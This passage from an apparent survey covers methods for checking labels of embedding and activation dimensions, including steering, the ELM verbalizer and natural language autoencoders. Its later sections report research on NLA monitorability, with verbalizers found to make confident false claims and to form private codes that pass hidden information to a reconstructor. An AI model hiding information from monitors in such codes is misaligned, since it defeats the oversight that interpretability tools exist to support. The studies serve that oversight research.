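In one set of edits from 2024, the original text described research into software that helps people think more clearly. Raising a latent labelled "Nautical terms and situations" turned it into a text about ships and their crews. The new theme matched the label, but adding the latent's direction to the vector also changed much of the original wording. This is probably because directions overlap, so moving the vector along one also moves it along others.

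A slower method reduces the overlap by searching for a vector whose latents all have the desired values. If $f$ is the encoder and $z^*$ is the original list of latents with one value changed, the method looks for

$$h' = \arg\min_h \lVert f(h) - z^* \rVert^2$$

O'Neill and colleagues tried a similar approach for search. Their edit with the nautical latent preserved more of the sentence's structure but still removed the mention of software. They hand-picked these examples and did not report how often such edits succeed. The decoder can also add errors. Raising a latent for French produced ungrammatical French, and the fault could lie in the direction or in the decoder, which was trained mostly on English.

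### Effects inside language models

Researchers have developed more systematic tests of effects for language models, whose output they can read directly. Huang and colleagues swap a neuron's value between two inputs. A model that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 should complete "The year after 1990 is" with 1991. If the neuron carries the year, giving it the value from the second prompt while the model processes the first should change the answer from 2024 to 1991. In general, for a first input $b$, a second input $s$ and a neuron $a$,

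$$\text{output}\big(b \text{ with } a \leftarrow a(s)\big) = \text{output}(s)$$

The test uses only tasks that the model always gets right, so a wrong answer after a swap can't be because the task was too hard. In this test, the GPT-2 XL neurons showed no sign of the causal role that their labels implied.

Another of their results may explain why. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each label's concept from the values of several neurons. The average F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels were similar to the one being tested, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Many neurons therefore carried information about the concept, and changing one would leave most of it intact.

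The same test would work for an embedding. The analyst could embed the queries "late ferry to Dublin" and "ferry to Dublin", replace the first query's value for latent 4071 with the second's, and see whether the search results change from reports of delays to timetables.

Paulo and colleagues measure effects with text that a model generates. They let the model continue a prompt once normally and once with a latent changed. A scorer then calculates how probable the label is after reading each continuation. The intervention score is

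$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

averaged over prompts. If the changed text makes the label four times as probable, the score for that prompt is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A strong enough change can make a model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, which would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare scores only between changes of equal strength, which they measure by how far each one shifts the model's probabilities for the next token.

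The score was higher for latents of a trained SAE than for those of a random one, and higher for real labels than for labels assigned at random. It also reflected meaning that prediction tests had missed. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activated this latent had no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing.

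Paulo and colleagues wrote two labels for each latent, one from the texts that activate it and one from its effects. They scored the first with fuzzing and the second with interventions. Across latents, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, which suggests that some latents are easier to describe by what activates them and others by what they do. Because the scores belong to different labels, the correlation doesn't show that labels with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects.

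More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found closer agreement between the two in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents of Gemma 2 9B with tags that people had given their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then raised each latent while the model followed unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its English, for following the instruction and for including the concept in the label. The overall rating was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that included the concept but ignored the instruction got zero.

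These labels predicted effects much better than Neuronpedia's labels did for randomly chosen latents. Part of the difference came from the choice of latents, because Neuronpedia's labels also predicted effects better for the selected latents than for random ones. But the new labels did almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the step that screened latents for their effect on the output. So a label based only on which posts activate a latent can predict its effects well, at least for the best-matching latents in a language model.

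A label can pass a steering test and still be too narrow. Steering with a latent for American sport could make a model write about baseball, and the label "baseball" would then get a high rating. They therefore go too far in arguing that successful steering can confirm that a label is the "ground truth" and not an accident of the dataset. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

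### Edits that no real text would produce

An edited vector may not resemble the vector of any real text. If latent 4071 never exceeds 9 on real texts, setting it to 20 shows what the search engine does with an input it will never receive. Even a normal value can be unrealistic in combination with the others, for instance if a latent for cancelled flights is active while every latent for travel is zero. Researchers sometimes create unrealistic vectors on purpose, for example by moving a film's vector outside the range of existing films and asking a language model to describe the result.

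A label test should keep edited vectors closer to those of real texts. The analyst can keep the latent within the range it takes on real texts, or copy its value from another text, as Huang and colleagues do. She can measure the distance from the edited vector to the nearest real one and compare it with the usual distance between neighbours. She can also pass the edited vector through the encoder again to see which other latents have changed. If raising latent 4071 has also activated the latent for complaints about airlines, either could have caused the new ranking.

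Keeping changes to the vector within the range of values found in the collection also reveals dimensions that track a concept without affecting the search results. Suppose a raw coordinate rises steadily with the formality of a document, but only from 0.010 to 0.012 across the whole collection. If the query's value is 0.011, the coordinate can change the difference between two documents' scores by at most 0.000022. If the scores of neighbouring documents in the ranking differ by 0.01, that is far too little to change their order, so the coordinate has no influence on this search even though the label "formality" is correct. Raising one document's value to 5 would add about 0.055 to its score and move it up the ranking, but no document in the collection has a value close to that.

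## Language models that read an embedding directly, and their consistency tests

A verbalizer takes the vector itself as input, so it can describe an edited vector even when no real text matches it and an explainer would have no text to work from. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) introduces a verbalizer built at Google, the Embedding Language Model (ELM). ELM writes a plot summary or a review from a film's vector, and a profile of a viewer's taste from that viewer's vector. The paper also proposes two automatic tests of whether the text matches the vector.

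### How a vector enters a language model

A language model first turns each token of its prompt into a vector, so its later layers only process vectors. ELM puts an outside vector in a position where a token's vector would normally go. Because the outside vector comes from a different space, a small network called the adapter converts it first. If $w$ is the film's vector, $E_A$ the adapter, $E_0$ the step that turns tokens into vectors and $M_0$ the rest of the model, then

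$$\text{output} = M_0\big(E_0(\text{Summarise}),\ E_0(\text{the}),\ E_0(\text{film}),\ E_A(w)\big)$$

The film takes up a single position, like a word the model has to learn.

The researchers created the training data by giving a large language model, PaLM 2-L, a film's title and an instruction such as "Write a long summary". They then trained ELM, which they built from the smaller PaLM 2-XS, to reproduce PaLM 2-L's answer from the same instruction with the film's vector in place of its title.

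Tennenholtz and colleagues trained only the adapter for the first 20,000 steps, then the whole model for the next 300,000. They call the first stage essential. In a toy test, a model had to output "one" for the vector (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). It still gave the same answer for both vectors after 100,000 steps when they trained everything at once, but learned the task in under 1,000 when they trained the adapter first.

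Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *ctELM* that the first stage mattered much less. Their open-source version describes abstracts of clinical trials. With 1.2 million training examples, it scored almost as well without the separate first stage and took half the time to train. They adjusted only a small part of the language model, which may be why it didn't get stuck like the toy model.

### Target texts by another model

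The films and viewers come from MovieLens 25M, a dataset of 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 people. Each film has a semantic embedding, which a text-embedding model made from plot descriptions and reviews. Each viewer has a behavioral embedding, computed only from ratings using the dot-product method that Steck and colleagues describe.

ELM was trained on 24 film tasks. In some, it writes a summary, a negative review or a funnier version of the plot. In others, it receives two film vectors and compares the films or writes a plot that blends them. A separate model was trained on the user-profile task. Its target texts came from PaLM 2-L, which was given the titles of five films a viewer had rated highly and five the viewer had rated poorly, and described such a person in ten bullet points.

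PaLM 2-L's answers were sometimes false. In one published example, it recommended *Houston, We Have a Problem!* (2016) as a documentary about the Apollo 13 mission featuring interviews with the astronauts. The film is a mock documentary about a Yugoslav space programme. PaLM 2-L also seems to have written the plots and reviews that the semantic embeddings are based on. If so, this film's vector may well encode a documentary about Apollo 13, and an accurate description of the vector could be wrong about the film.

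The profiles are often too general. One describes a viewer who prefers films with "a strong plot and well-developed characters" and appreciates a good soundtrack, which is true of most people.

### Two ways to check a text against its vector

Semantic consistency (SC) measures whether the text, once embedded, lands near the vector it describes. If $o$ is the generated text and $P$ the embedding model, then

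$$\mathrm{SC}(o, w) = \cos\big(P(o),\, w\big)$$

A task involving two films has no single input vector. According to the paper's appendix, the comparison uses the embedding of the ground-truth text, which for these tasks is presumably PaLM 2-L's answer.

Behavioral consistency (BC) measures whether the text helps to predict what people like. A ranking program $\rho$ reads the profile $o_u$ of viewer $u$ and puts a set of films in order. The score compares that order with the viewer's real ratings $R_u$:

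$$\mathrm{BC}(o_u, u) = \text{RankingScore}\big(R_u,\ \rho(o_u)\big)$$

Suppose a viewer ranks four films as comedy, romance, war, horror, and the program's order is comedy, war, romance, horror. With rank correlation as the ranking score, the two swapped films give

$$1 - \frac{6\,(0^2+1^2+1^2+0^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.8$$

For the film tasks, the program instead uses the text about a film to rank viewers by how much they will like it.

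### High scores for wrong comparisons

Across the 24 film tasks, average SC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, and BC, measured as a rank correlation, ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. A hundred people also rated ELM's output, with 40 texts per task, on whether each text agreed with the film's plot, was coherent and did what the task required. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the rating for agreement with the plot was above 0.8 for 17 of the 24 tasks, which suggests that the texts were usually related to the right film.

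For two of the comparison tasks, however, the automatic scores and the human ratings point in opposite directions.

| Task | SC | BC | Agreement with plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Similarities" | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| "Common with nn" | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

In the "Similarities" task, the model lists three similarities and three differences between two randomly chosen films. In "Common with nn", it describes what a film has in common with a nearest neighbour, a film whose vector is close to its own. Both automatic scores are higher for "Similarities", although the raters thought the answers to that task often didn't match the films' plots.

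The layout of the answers may explain part of this. In the published example of a "similarities" answer, each point begins with "Both movies" or contrasts "the first movie" with "the second movie". A text with the same layout but the wrong facts could still be close to the target. For "common with nn", PaLM 2-L's example answer was that both films were British dramas, came out in the 2010s and had a rating of 7.3 on IMDb. If ELM had listed three other true facts, its text would have been just as correct but less similar to the target. Neighbours are also easier to describe correctly, since anything typical of that part of the space probably applies to both films.

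Across all 24 tasks, the correlation between SC and agreement with the plot is only about 0.34. This is a correlation between tasks, so SC could be better or worse at separating good descriptions from bad ones within a single task. But a high average SC doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions.

The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either, because the raters were judging plausibility, and real reviews were sometimes less plausible than generated ones. In a second experiment, on clothing sold by Amazon, raters gave generated positive reviews 0.92 for consistency with the product's description, but gave customers' real positive reviews only 0.76. Real customers mention odd things, such as giving a shirt to their daughter, while a generated review can stick to what is typical. For negative reviews, the real ones scored slightly higher, at 0.77 against 0.72.

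### Why a cosine of 0.86 may be low

An SC of 0.86 sounds high because the maximum is 1, but unrelated items may also have a high cosine. Suppose every film's vector is the sum of a component $c$ that all films share and a component $u_i$ of its own. If $c$ has length 2, each $u_i$ has length 1 and all these components are perpendicular to one another, then for two unrelated films

$$\cos(c+u_i,\ c+u_j) = \frac{c\cdot c}{|c+u_i|\,|c+u_j|} = \frac{4}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = 0.8$$

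A description of the wrong film would therefore score 0.8 if the two films are unrelated. If they are related, their film-specific components have a nonzero cosine $s$, and the score is $(4+s)/5$. Solving for $s$ shows how much of a score is specific to the film.

| Cosine of the whole vectors | Cosine of the films' own components |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0 |
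| 0.77 | −0.15 |

These lengths are invented. The real floor for ELM is unknown because neither the paper nor its appendices report SC for mismatched texts and vectors. The only chance baseline is a random ranking of films, used for the behavioral consistency of user profiles.

An analyst could easily run the missing control by comparing each description with the vectors of other films and reporting the average cosine beside the real score. She could also count how often a description is closer to its own film than to any other. For the two-film tasks, the mismatched text has to come from the same task, because texts with the same layout will have a higher cosine even when they are mismatched.

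The clinical-trial experiments suggest how little SC can reveal. Ondov and colleagues compared their model with Vec2Text, an older method that reconstructs a text from its embedding by repeatedly correcting its output. The best version of Vec2Text produced phrases such as "cumulative femur relapse" and the claim that vitamin D deficiency is a risk factor for "developing sun exposure". A language model also judged whether each output described the same trial as the original abstract, and how fluent it was.

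| | Vec2Text | ctELM |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Same trial as the original | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Vec2Text had an easier task in one respect, because it received a separate vector for each section of the abstract. Even so, an SC of 0.86 is much less impressive when nonsense can score 0.82. A version of Vec2Text that worked from a single vector averaged 0.70, so the baseline for unrelated trials is presumably lower than that. ctELM's errors are also harder to notice than Vec2Text's because its prose is fluent. It replaced the drug tropisetron with granisetron, another treatment for nausea, and changed the number of patients from 463 to 1,000.

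### Details that the vector may not contain

The embedding model that produces the vector also embeds the description for SC. If it gives almost the same vector to a trial with 463 patients and one with 1,000, stating the wrong number in the description will hardly lower the score. The vector may then contain no usable information about the number of patients, in which case any number in the description is a guess. SC can detect a description that conflicts with the vector, but not one that adds details the vector doesn't contain.

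Embedding the description with a different model might expose the wrong number, but it wouldn't show whether the vector contained the right one. To find out, the analyst can train a classifier to predict the detail from the vectors and test it on new items. If the classifier does no better than guessing, she should be suspicious of any description that includes the detail.

A verbalizer can easily add details that aren't in the vector, because its language model was trained on text about films before it was given any vectors. One rating form shows the plot of a film in which a cartoon rabbit hires a human detective to clear him of murder. ELM's funnier version had a crime boss called Egghead, a kidnapped scientist, and a rabbit, a fox and a bear who save the city. The rabbit and the crime could come from the vector and the scientist probably doesn't, but a reader can't tell this from the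 text alone.

A clearer case comes from an experiment in which Tennenholtz and colleagues averaged the vectors for *Forrest Gump* and *I, Robot* and asked ELM for a plot. ELM wrote about a kind, naive man in South Carolina who finds a damaged robot in a crashed spaceship. The plot is a sensible blend of the two films, but the man is called Charlie Baileygates, the name of the hero of a third film, *Me, Myself & Irene*. The name more likely comes from the language model's memory than from the averaged vector.

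ELM scored higher on such halfway points than GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L, which had to blend the films or user profiles from text alone. Those models had no access to the embedding space that determined the SC scores, so the comparison is good evidence that ELM learned something about the space, but much weaker evidence that the details in the plots it writes are faithful to the vectors.

Ondov and colleagues tested averaged vectors with two medically trained co-authors. Each saw a real abstract beside one that ctELM had generated from the average of two trials' vectors, and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong in 44% of 50 pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The generated abstracts were therefore plausible, but the co-authors never compared them with the trials whose vectors were averaged.

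### Another person's profile as a control

Behavioral consistency is less circular, because the ratings come from people. But in Tennenholtz and colleagues' experiments, the ranking program used the same text-embedding model as SC and ordered films by their similarity to the profile. The test also gave zero stars to any film the viewer had not rated. The average viewer in MovieLens has rated about one film in 400, so if the test films came evenly from the whole catalogue, nearly all would count as zero. A profile could then score well by predicting which films people watch at all, and "enjoys popular films" might be enough to do that.

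A better control is to give the ranking program another user's profile. Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) did this at Spotify in *Textual User Taste*. Their profiles come from listening data rather than a vector, so the results are evidence about the test, not about verbalizers. The ranking program was a language model. It ranked five tracks, one of which the user later played, and the score was the mean reciprocal rank of that track. Random ordering would give $(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15)/5 = 0.457$.

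| Profile | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.776 |
| None | 0.656 |
| Another user's | 0.477 |
| Random ordering (calculated) | 0.457 |

The user's own profile adds only 0.12 to the language model's score with no profile. The gain over random ordering is 0.32, since the model does fairly well without a profile, perhaps because it can identify popular tracks. A random baseline like the one for ELM's user profiles can therefore exaggerate what a description contributes. The ranking did depend on the profile's content, since the score was low with another user's profile. Fazelnia and colleagues point out that this doesn't make every statement in a profile correct.

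A written profile can also predict well while omitting much of what the user's embedding contains. *Embedding-Aligned Language Models* (2024) tests for this by training an encoder to turn each profile back into the embedding.

### From describing a point to describing a direction

A verbalizer describes one item's whole vector, so it could describe every film perfectly without showing what any single dimension measures. To learn that, the analyst has to move a vector along the dimension and see how the description changes.

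The published experiments do this with concept activation vectors (CAVs). To find one, researchers collect items that have a property and items that lack it, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is the set of points $w$ where $v\cdot w + b = 0$, and the CAV is $v$, the direction perpendicular to that boundary. To move an item along the CAV, researchers add $\alpha v$ to the item's vector.

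Tennenholtz and colleagues made CAVs from tags that MovieLens users had given to films, such as "funny" or "terrifying". SC generally fell as films moved further along these directions, which is expected outside the range of real films. As viewers moved further, BC rose instead. The researchers suspect that moving the viewers gave them such extreme tastes that their ratings became easier to predict. If so, the rise isn't evidence that the descriptions became more accurate.

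In the ELM paper's worked example, the starting profile described someone who was "not a fan of light-hearted or comedic films". After the viewer's vector moved towards funny films, ELM's profile included a liking for films with a lot of humour. But an interest in foreign films also disappeared, and a taste for dark films became a dislike of them. The starting profile was target text from PaLM 2-L, not ELM's description of the unmoved vector, so some of the differences could be ELM's ordinary errors.

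In the more careful clinical-trial experiment, Ondov and colleagues collected 25 trials with only male participants and 25 with only female participants, leaving out conditions that affect one sex. GPT-4o then rewrote each abstract with the participants' sex reversed to form a minimal pair, so the classifier could not use the disease or the drug to tell the groups apart. The researchers moved other trials along the resulting CAV, generated abstracts from the new vectors, and had GPT-4o record the participants' sex.

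At $\alpha$ of around 1 or −1, the sex changed in all the abstracts. Values closer to 0 gave a mixture, including trials with both sexes or none stated. A CAV for age also worked, and at low strengths some of the generated trials had participants between childhood and old age. These results are stronger evidence than a high SC because they confirmed a specific prediction that could have failed. But the researchers counted only the property they meant to change, so the count would not have shown whether the move also changed something else, such as replacing one drug with another.

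The direction need not correspond to a word in the text. In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction from older to newer research findings in each of 407 biomedical topics. Their classifiers separated early from recent findings with an average accuracy of 85%. In three topics, they moved recent findings further along this direction, turned the new vectors into text, embedded that text and estimated its publication year. The estimates were generally later than those for existing findings, so the text retained the shift.

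That study compared the generated texts with the original findings, not with texts generated from unmoved vectors, so it doesn't isolate any shift caused by the text generator. Moving a vector too far also made the generated findings more alike, and the researchers kept $\alpha$ below 1.

All three studies began with a known property and looked for its direction. An analyst with an unlabelled dimension has the direction and must find the property. She could take 50 varied texts, have a verbalizer describe each one's vector before and after moving it along the dimension, and have an explainer identify what changes consistently. For latent 4071, the descriptions of a hotel opening, a ferry crossing and a court hearing might each come to mention a delay. She would need to repeat this with moves of the same length in random directions, because a verbalizer may mention certain subjects more often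 whenever a vector moves. The resulting label would still need a prediction test on real texts, since the verbalizer could make the same mistake all 50 times.

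## Rebuilding a vector from its description as a test of truth

ELM's semantic consistency test requires a model that can embed a description in the same space as the original vector. For activations inside a language model, two projects in 2026 avoided this requirement by training a reconstructor, a second model that turns the verbalizer's description back into a vector. Sviatoslav Chalnev published one version in March. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, followed in May and gave the method the name now in use, natural language autoencoder (NLA).

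Every description from an NLA comes with a score for how well the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from it. A high score shows that the description contains a lot of information about the vector, but several studies have found high-scoring descriptions that are mostly false. These studies all used activations inside language models, and none has been repeated on embeddings of texts, films or places.

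### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, the language model whose activations the verbalizer describes. As in ELM, the activation replaces a token's vector in the verbalizer's prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages, and the reconstructor receives only this text. The reconstructor keeps the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and an added linear step converts its final state into an estimate of the activation.

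If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstructor's guess, training minimises the squared error $\mathcal{L}$. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If the activations' average squared distance is 0.5 from the mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. Because the average is the baseline, a component that all the vectors share can't inflate the FVE, although it could inflate ELM's cosines.

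Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

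Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the versions that Anthropic released for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start, because a description can reduce the squared error without being readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

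### What the first descriptions got right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five kinds of information they expected the activations to contain. Scores on all five rose with the FVE, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

They also tested whether a description could identify something that affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. With a strong enough edit, the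 model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that part of the description corresponded to something the model used.

Many details were false, however. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims against the texts and found support for about 64% of claims about the theme, 28% about named entities and 24% about finer details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

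Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test whether reconstruction could identify the false ones. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, and they advise readers to trust recurring themes over specifics. They warn that the verbalizer, as a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a claim to a particular part of the vector.

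### Four true claims and one false one

A description can identify its vector without being entirely true. Suppose an analyst has embedded 1,000 travel reports and wants to find the one described as "A ferry from Dublin was cancelled in January because of a strike." Picking one report out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information. The description makes four true claims (a ferry, Dublin, a cancellation, January) and one false one, since the real cause was fog.

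If each claim fits one report in twenty, and the claims are independent, the four true ones supply $4 \times \log_2 20$, or about 17 bits. The right report fits four of the five claims. The chance that another report fits at least four is

$$5 \times 0.05^4 \times 0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.00003$$

so the chance that any of the other 999 does is about 3%. The false description therefore finds its report at least 97% of the time. Chalnev's result is of this kind. The descriptions singled out the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, which shows that they were informative but leaves room for a false claim in every one of them.

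Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the argument more generally. They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction. They accept that such wording sometimes changes the reconstruction, as in the rabbit experiment, but point out that the score depends on where the vector ends up, not on whether the words are true.

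They call a description faithful only if it gives the state the role it plays in producing the output, so even a perfectly accurate summary of the text would not meet their standard. Someone who only wants to know what an embedding encodes can accept a weaker standard. But the argument applies to that person too, because "fog" and "strike" are both claims about the input, and the score may not distinguish between them.

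### Exchanging a claim for a false one

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how often this happens with a released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. A separate model made one, two or four claims in each description false, changing as little else as possible. In one description, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The reconstructor then turned the original and altered descriptions into vectors, and the test recorded which vector was closer to the real activation.

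| Rival to the original description | Comparisons the original won |
|---|---|
| Description of an activation from another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one, two or four false claims | 56–64% |
| Same description with one word exchanged mechanically | 48–51% |

When the altered description contained one false claim, the original beat it 60% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which is compatible with guessing. The original and altered descriptions both had a 95% success rate at picking out their own activation from 40.

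The geometry explains how both can be true. The reconstruction from the original description missed the activation by an angle of 22 degrees on average. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For a move exactly at right angles, the new error $\theta$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The false claims did raise the error by about 0.06 degrees. A description from another conversation raised it by 24 degrees, and a light paraphrase, with every claim still intact, by 1.8. The score therefore penalised true claims in new words far more than a false claim in nearly the same words.

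The 60% figure may be too pessimistic. Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, but other researchers have found that most claims by a released verbalizer for the same model have no support in the text. When the original claim is false, the test compares two false claims, and the original should win half the time. If only 30% of the original claims were true, the original would have to win 84% of the comparisons in which it was true to produce the observed average ($0.3 \times 0.84 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 0.60$). To settle this, someone would need to repeat the test using only claims that a person has first checked against the conversation.

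Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took a different approach, also with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The study didn't assume that any claim was true. It changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and counted how often the reconstruction got clearly worse. To measure reconstruction, it used the control that was missing for ELM, the average cosine with mismatched activations:

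$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

where "floor" is the mismatched average, so 0 means chance. The descriptions scored 0.84, which is high. But the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, or 4% with the most lenient of three thresholds.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it succeeded only 28% of the time at recovering a topic known to be in the activation. If the claim test misses dependence at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. The score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it probably depends mostly on the description's general subject.

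The reason seems to be that the activations often don't contain the details. Simple classifiers reading the activations directly were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. When a detail is missing, the verbalizer can only guess, as with the number of patients in ctELM's abstracts, and a wrong guess barely affects the score.

### False words that the reconstructor understands

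A false claim can also improve the reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "lamp" when a story is about a mirror. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it can learn that "lamp" stands for a mirror. The pair then reconstructs the vector well, but the description misleads anyone who reads it.

Dingeto looked for such private codes in synthetic stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the correct value of every detail was known. The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. At the affected places in the templates, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One code occupied the place for a detail that came later in the text than the activation. The activation couldn't have contained that detail, so the verbalizer was using that part of the sentence to transmit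 something else.

A second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions revealed the codes. The result depended on 53–89% of the claims at the coded places with the original reconstructor, but on only 8–23% with the independent one. It still depended on true claims, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reconstructing vectors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and they found little evidence of codes. Denamganaï found that a typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 2% of the distance to another conversation's description. These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but they could miss a code in which "lamp" means a mirror. A translator would turn "lamp" into "lampe", and the reconstructor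 could still decode it as a mirror. Only an independent reconstructor or a check of the claims would reveal a code made of consistently false statements. We don't know how common such codes are in large NLAs, because the synthetic texts had a small vocabulary and rigid templates that may have made codes easy to learn.

A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows how far the accuracy of a reconstruction can diverge from the truth of the description. The researchers trained one NLA normally. For another, they asked Claude to write only false statements for the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared both verbalizers' claims with the texts and scored each one from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

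| | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Average truth score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal warm start | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False warm start | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as the first from descriptions that were almost entirely false. It may have done this without learning an elaborate code, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when asked for falsehoods, and those words matter a great deal for an activation at that position. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

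Training does remove some kinds of falsehood. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence was gone from all the verbalizer's descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and in that case training doesn't push the verbalizer to drop it.

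### Better reconstruction, more invented details

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected the descriptions to become truer. In the experiment with the Carthage sentence, the normally trained NLA's average truth score fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning.

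*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in three open models. The researchers had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims. For NLAs the researchers trained themselves by the same recipe, the figure was 78–84%. Unsupported claims and writing defects increased with the FVE, and a combined index of the two correlated with it at 0.78 to 0.96.

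Some of these claims may be true of the activation even though the text doesn't support them, for instance if the model was predicting a certain word next. But this can't explain all of them. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave three other names for him, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Yet the descriptions were also becoming more informative. A language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also asked questions that a general summary couldn't answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic and the same words, so a description has to get the roles right to help answer who lent the book. Descriptions became more accurate about such distinctions in the first few hundred steps. The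 invented names may even be part of the improvement, because "Gellell" and "Ellzell" end like "Grizzell" and so could help a reconstructor more than the accurate phrase "a man's real name" would.

How much truthfulness suffers depends on the model and on the judge. Truthfulness stayed flat for Claude models and got worse for smaller open ones, and the studies defined a supported claim differently. But no study so far has found that training for reconstruction alone substantially reduces invented details.

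### A describer that sees only the text

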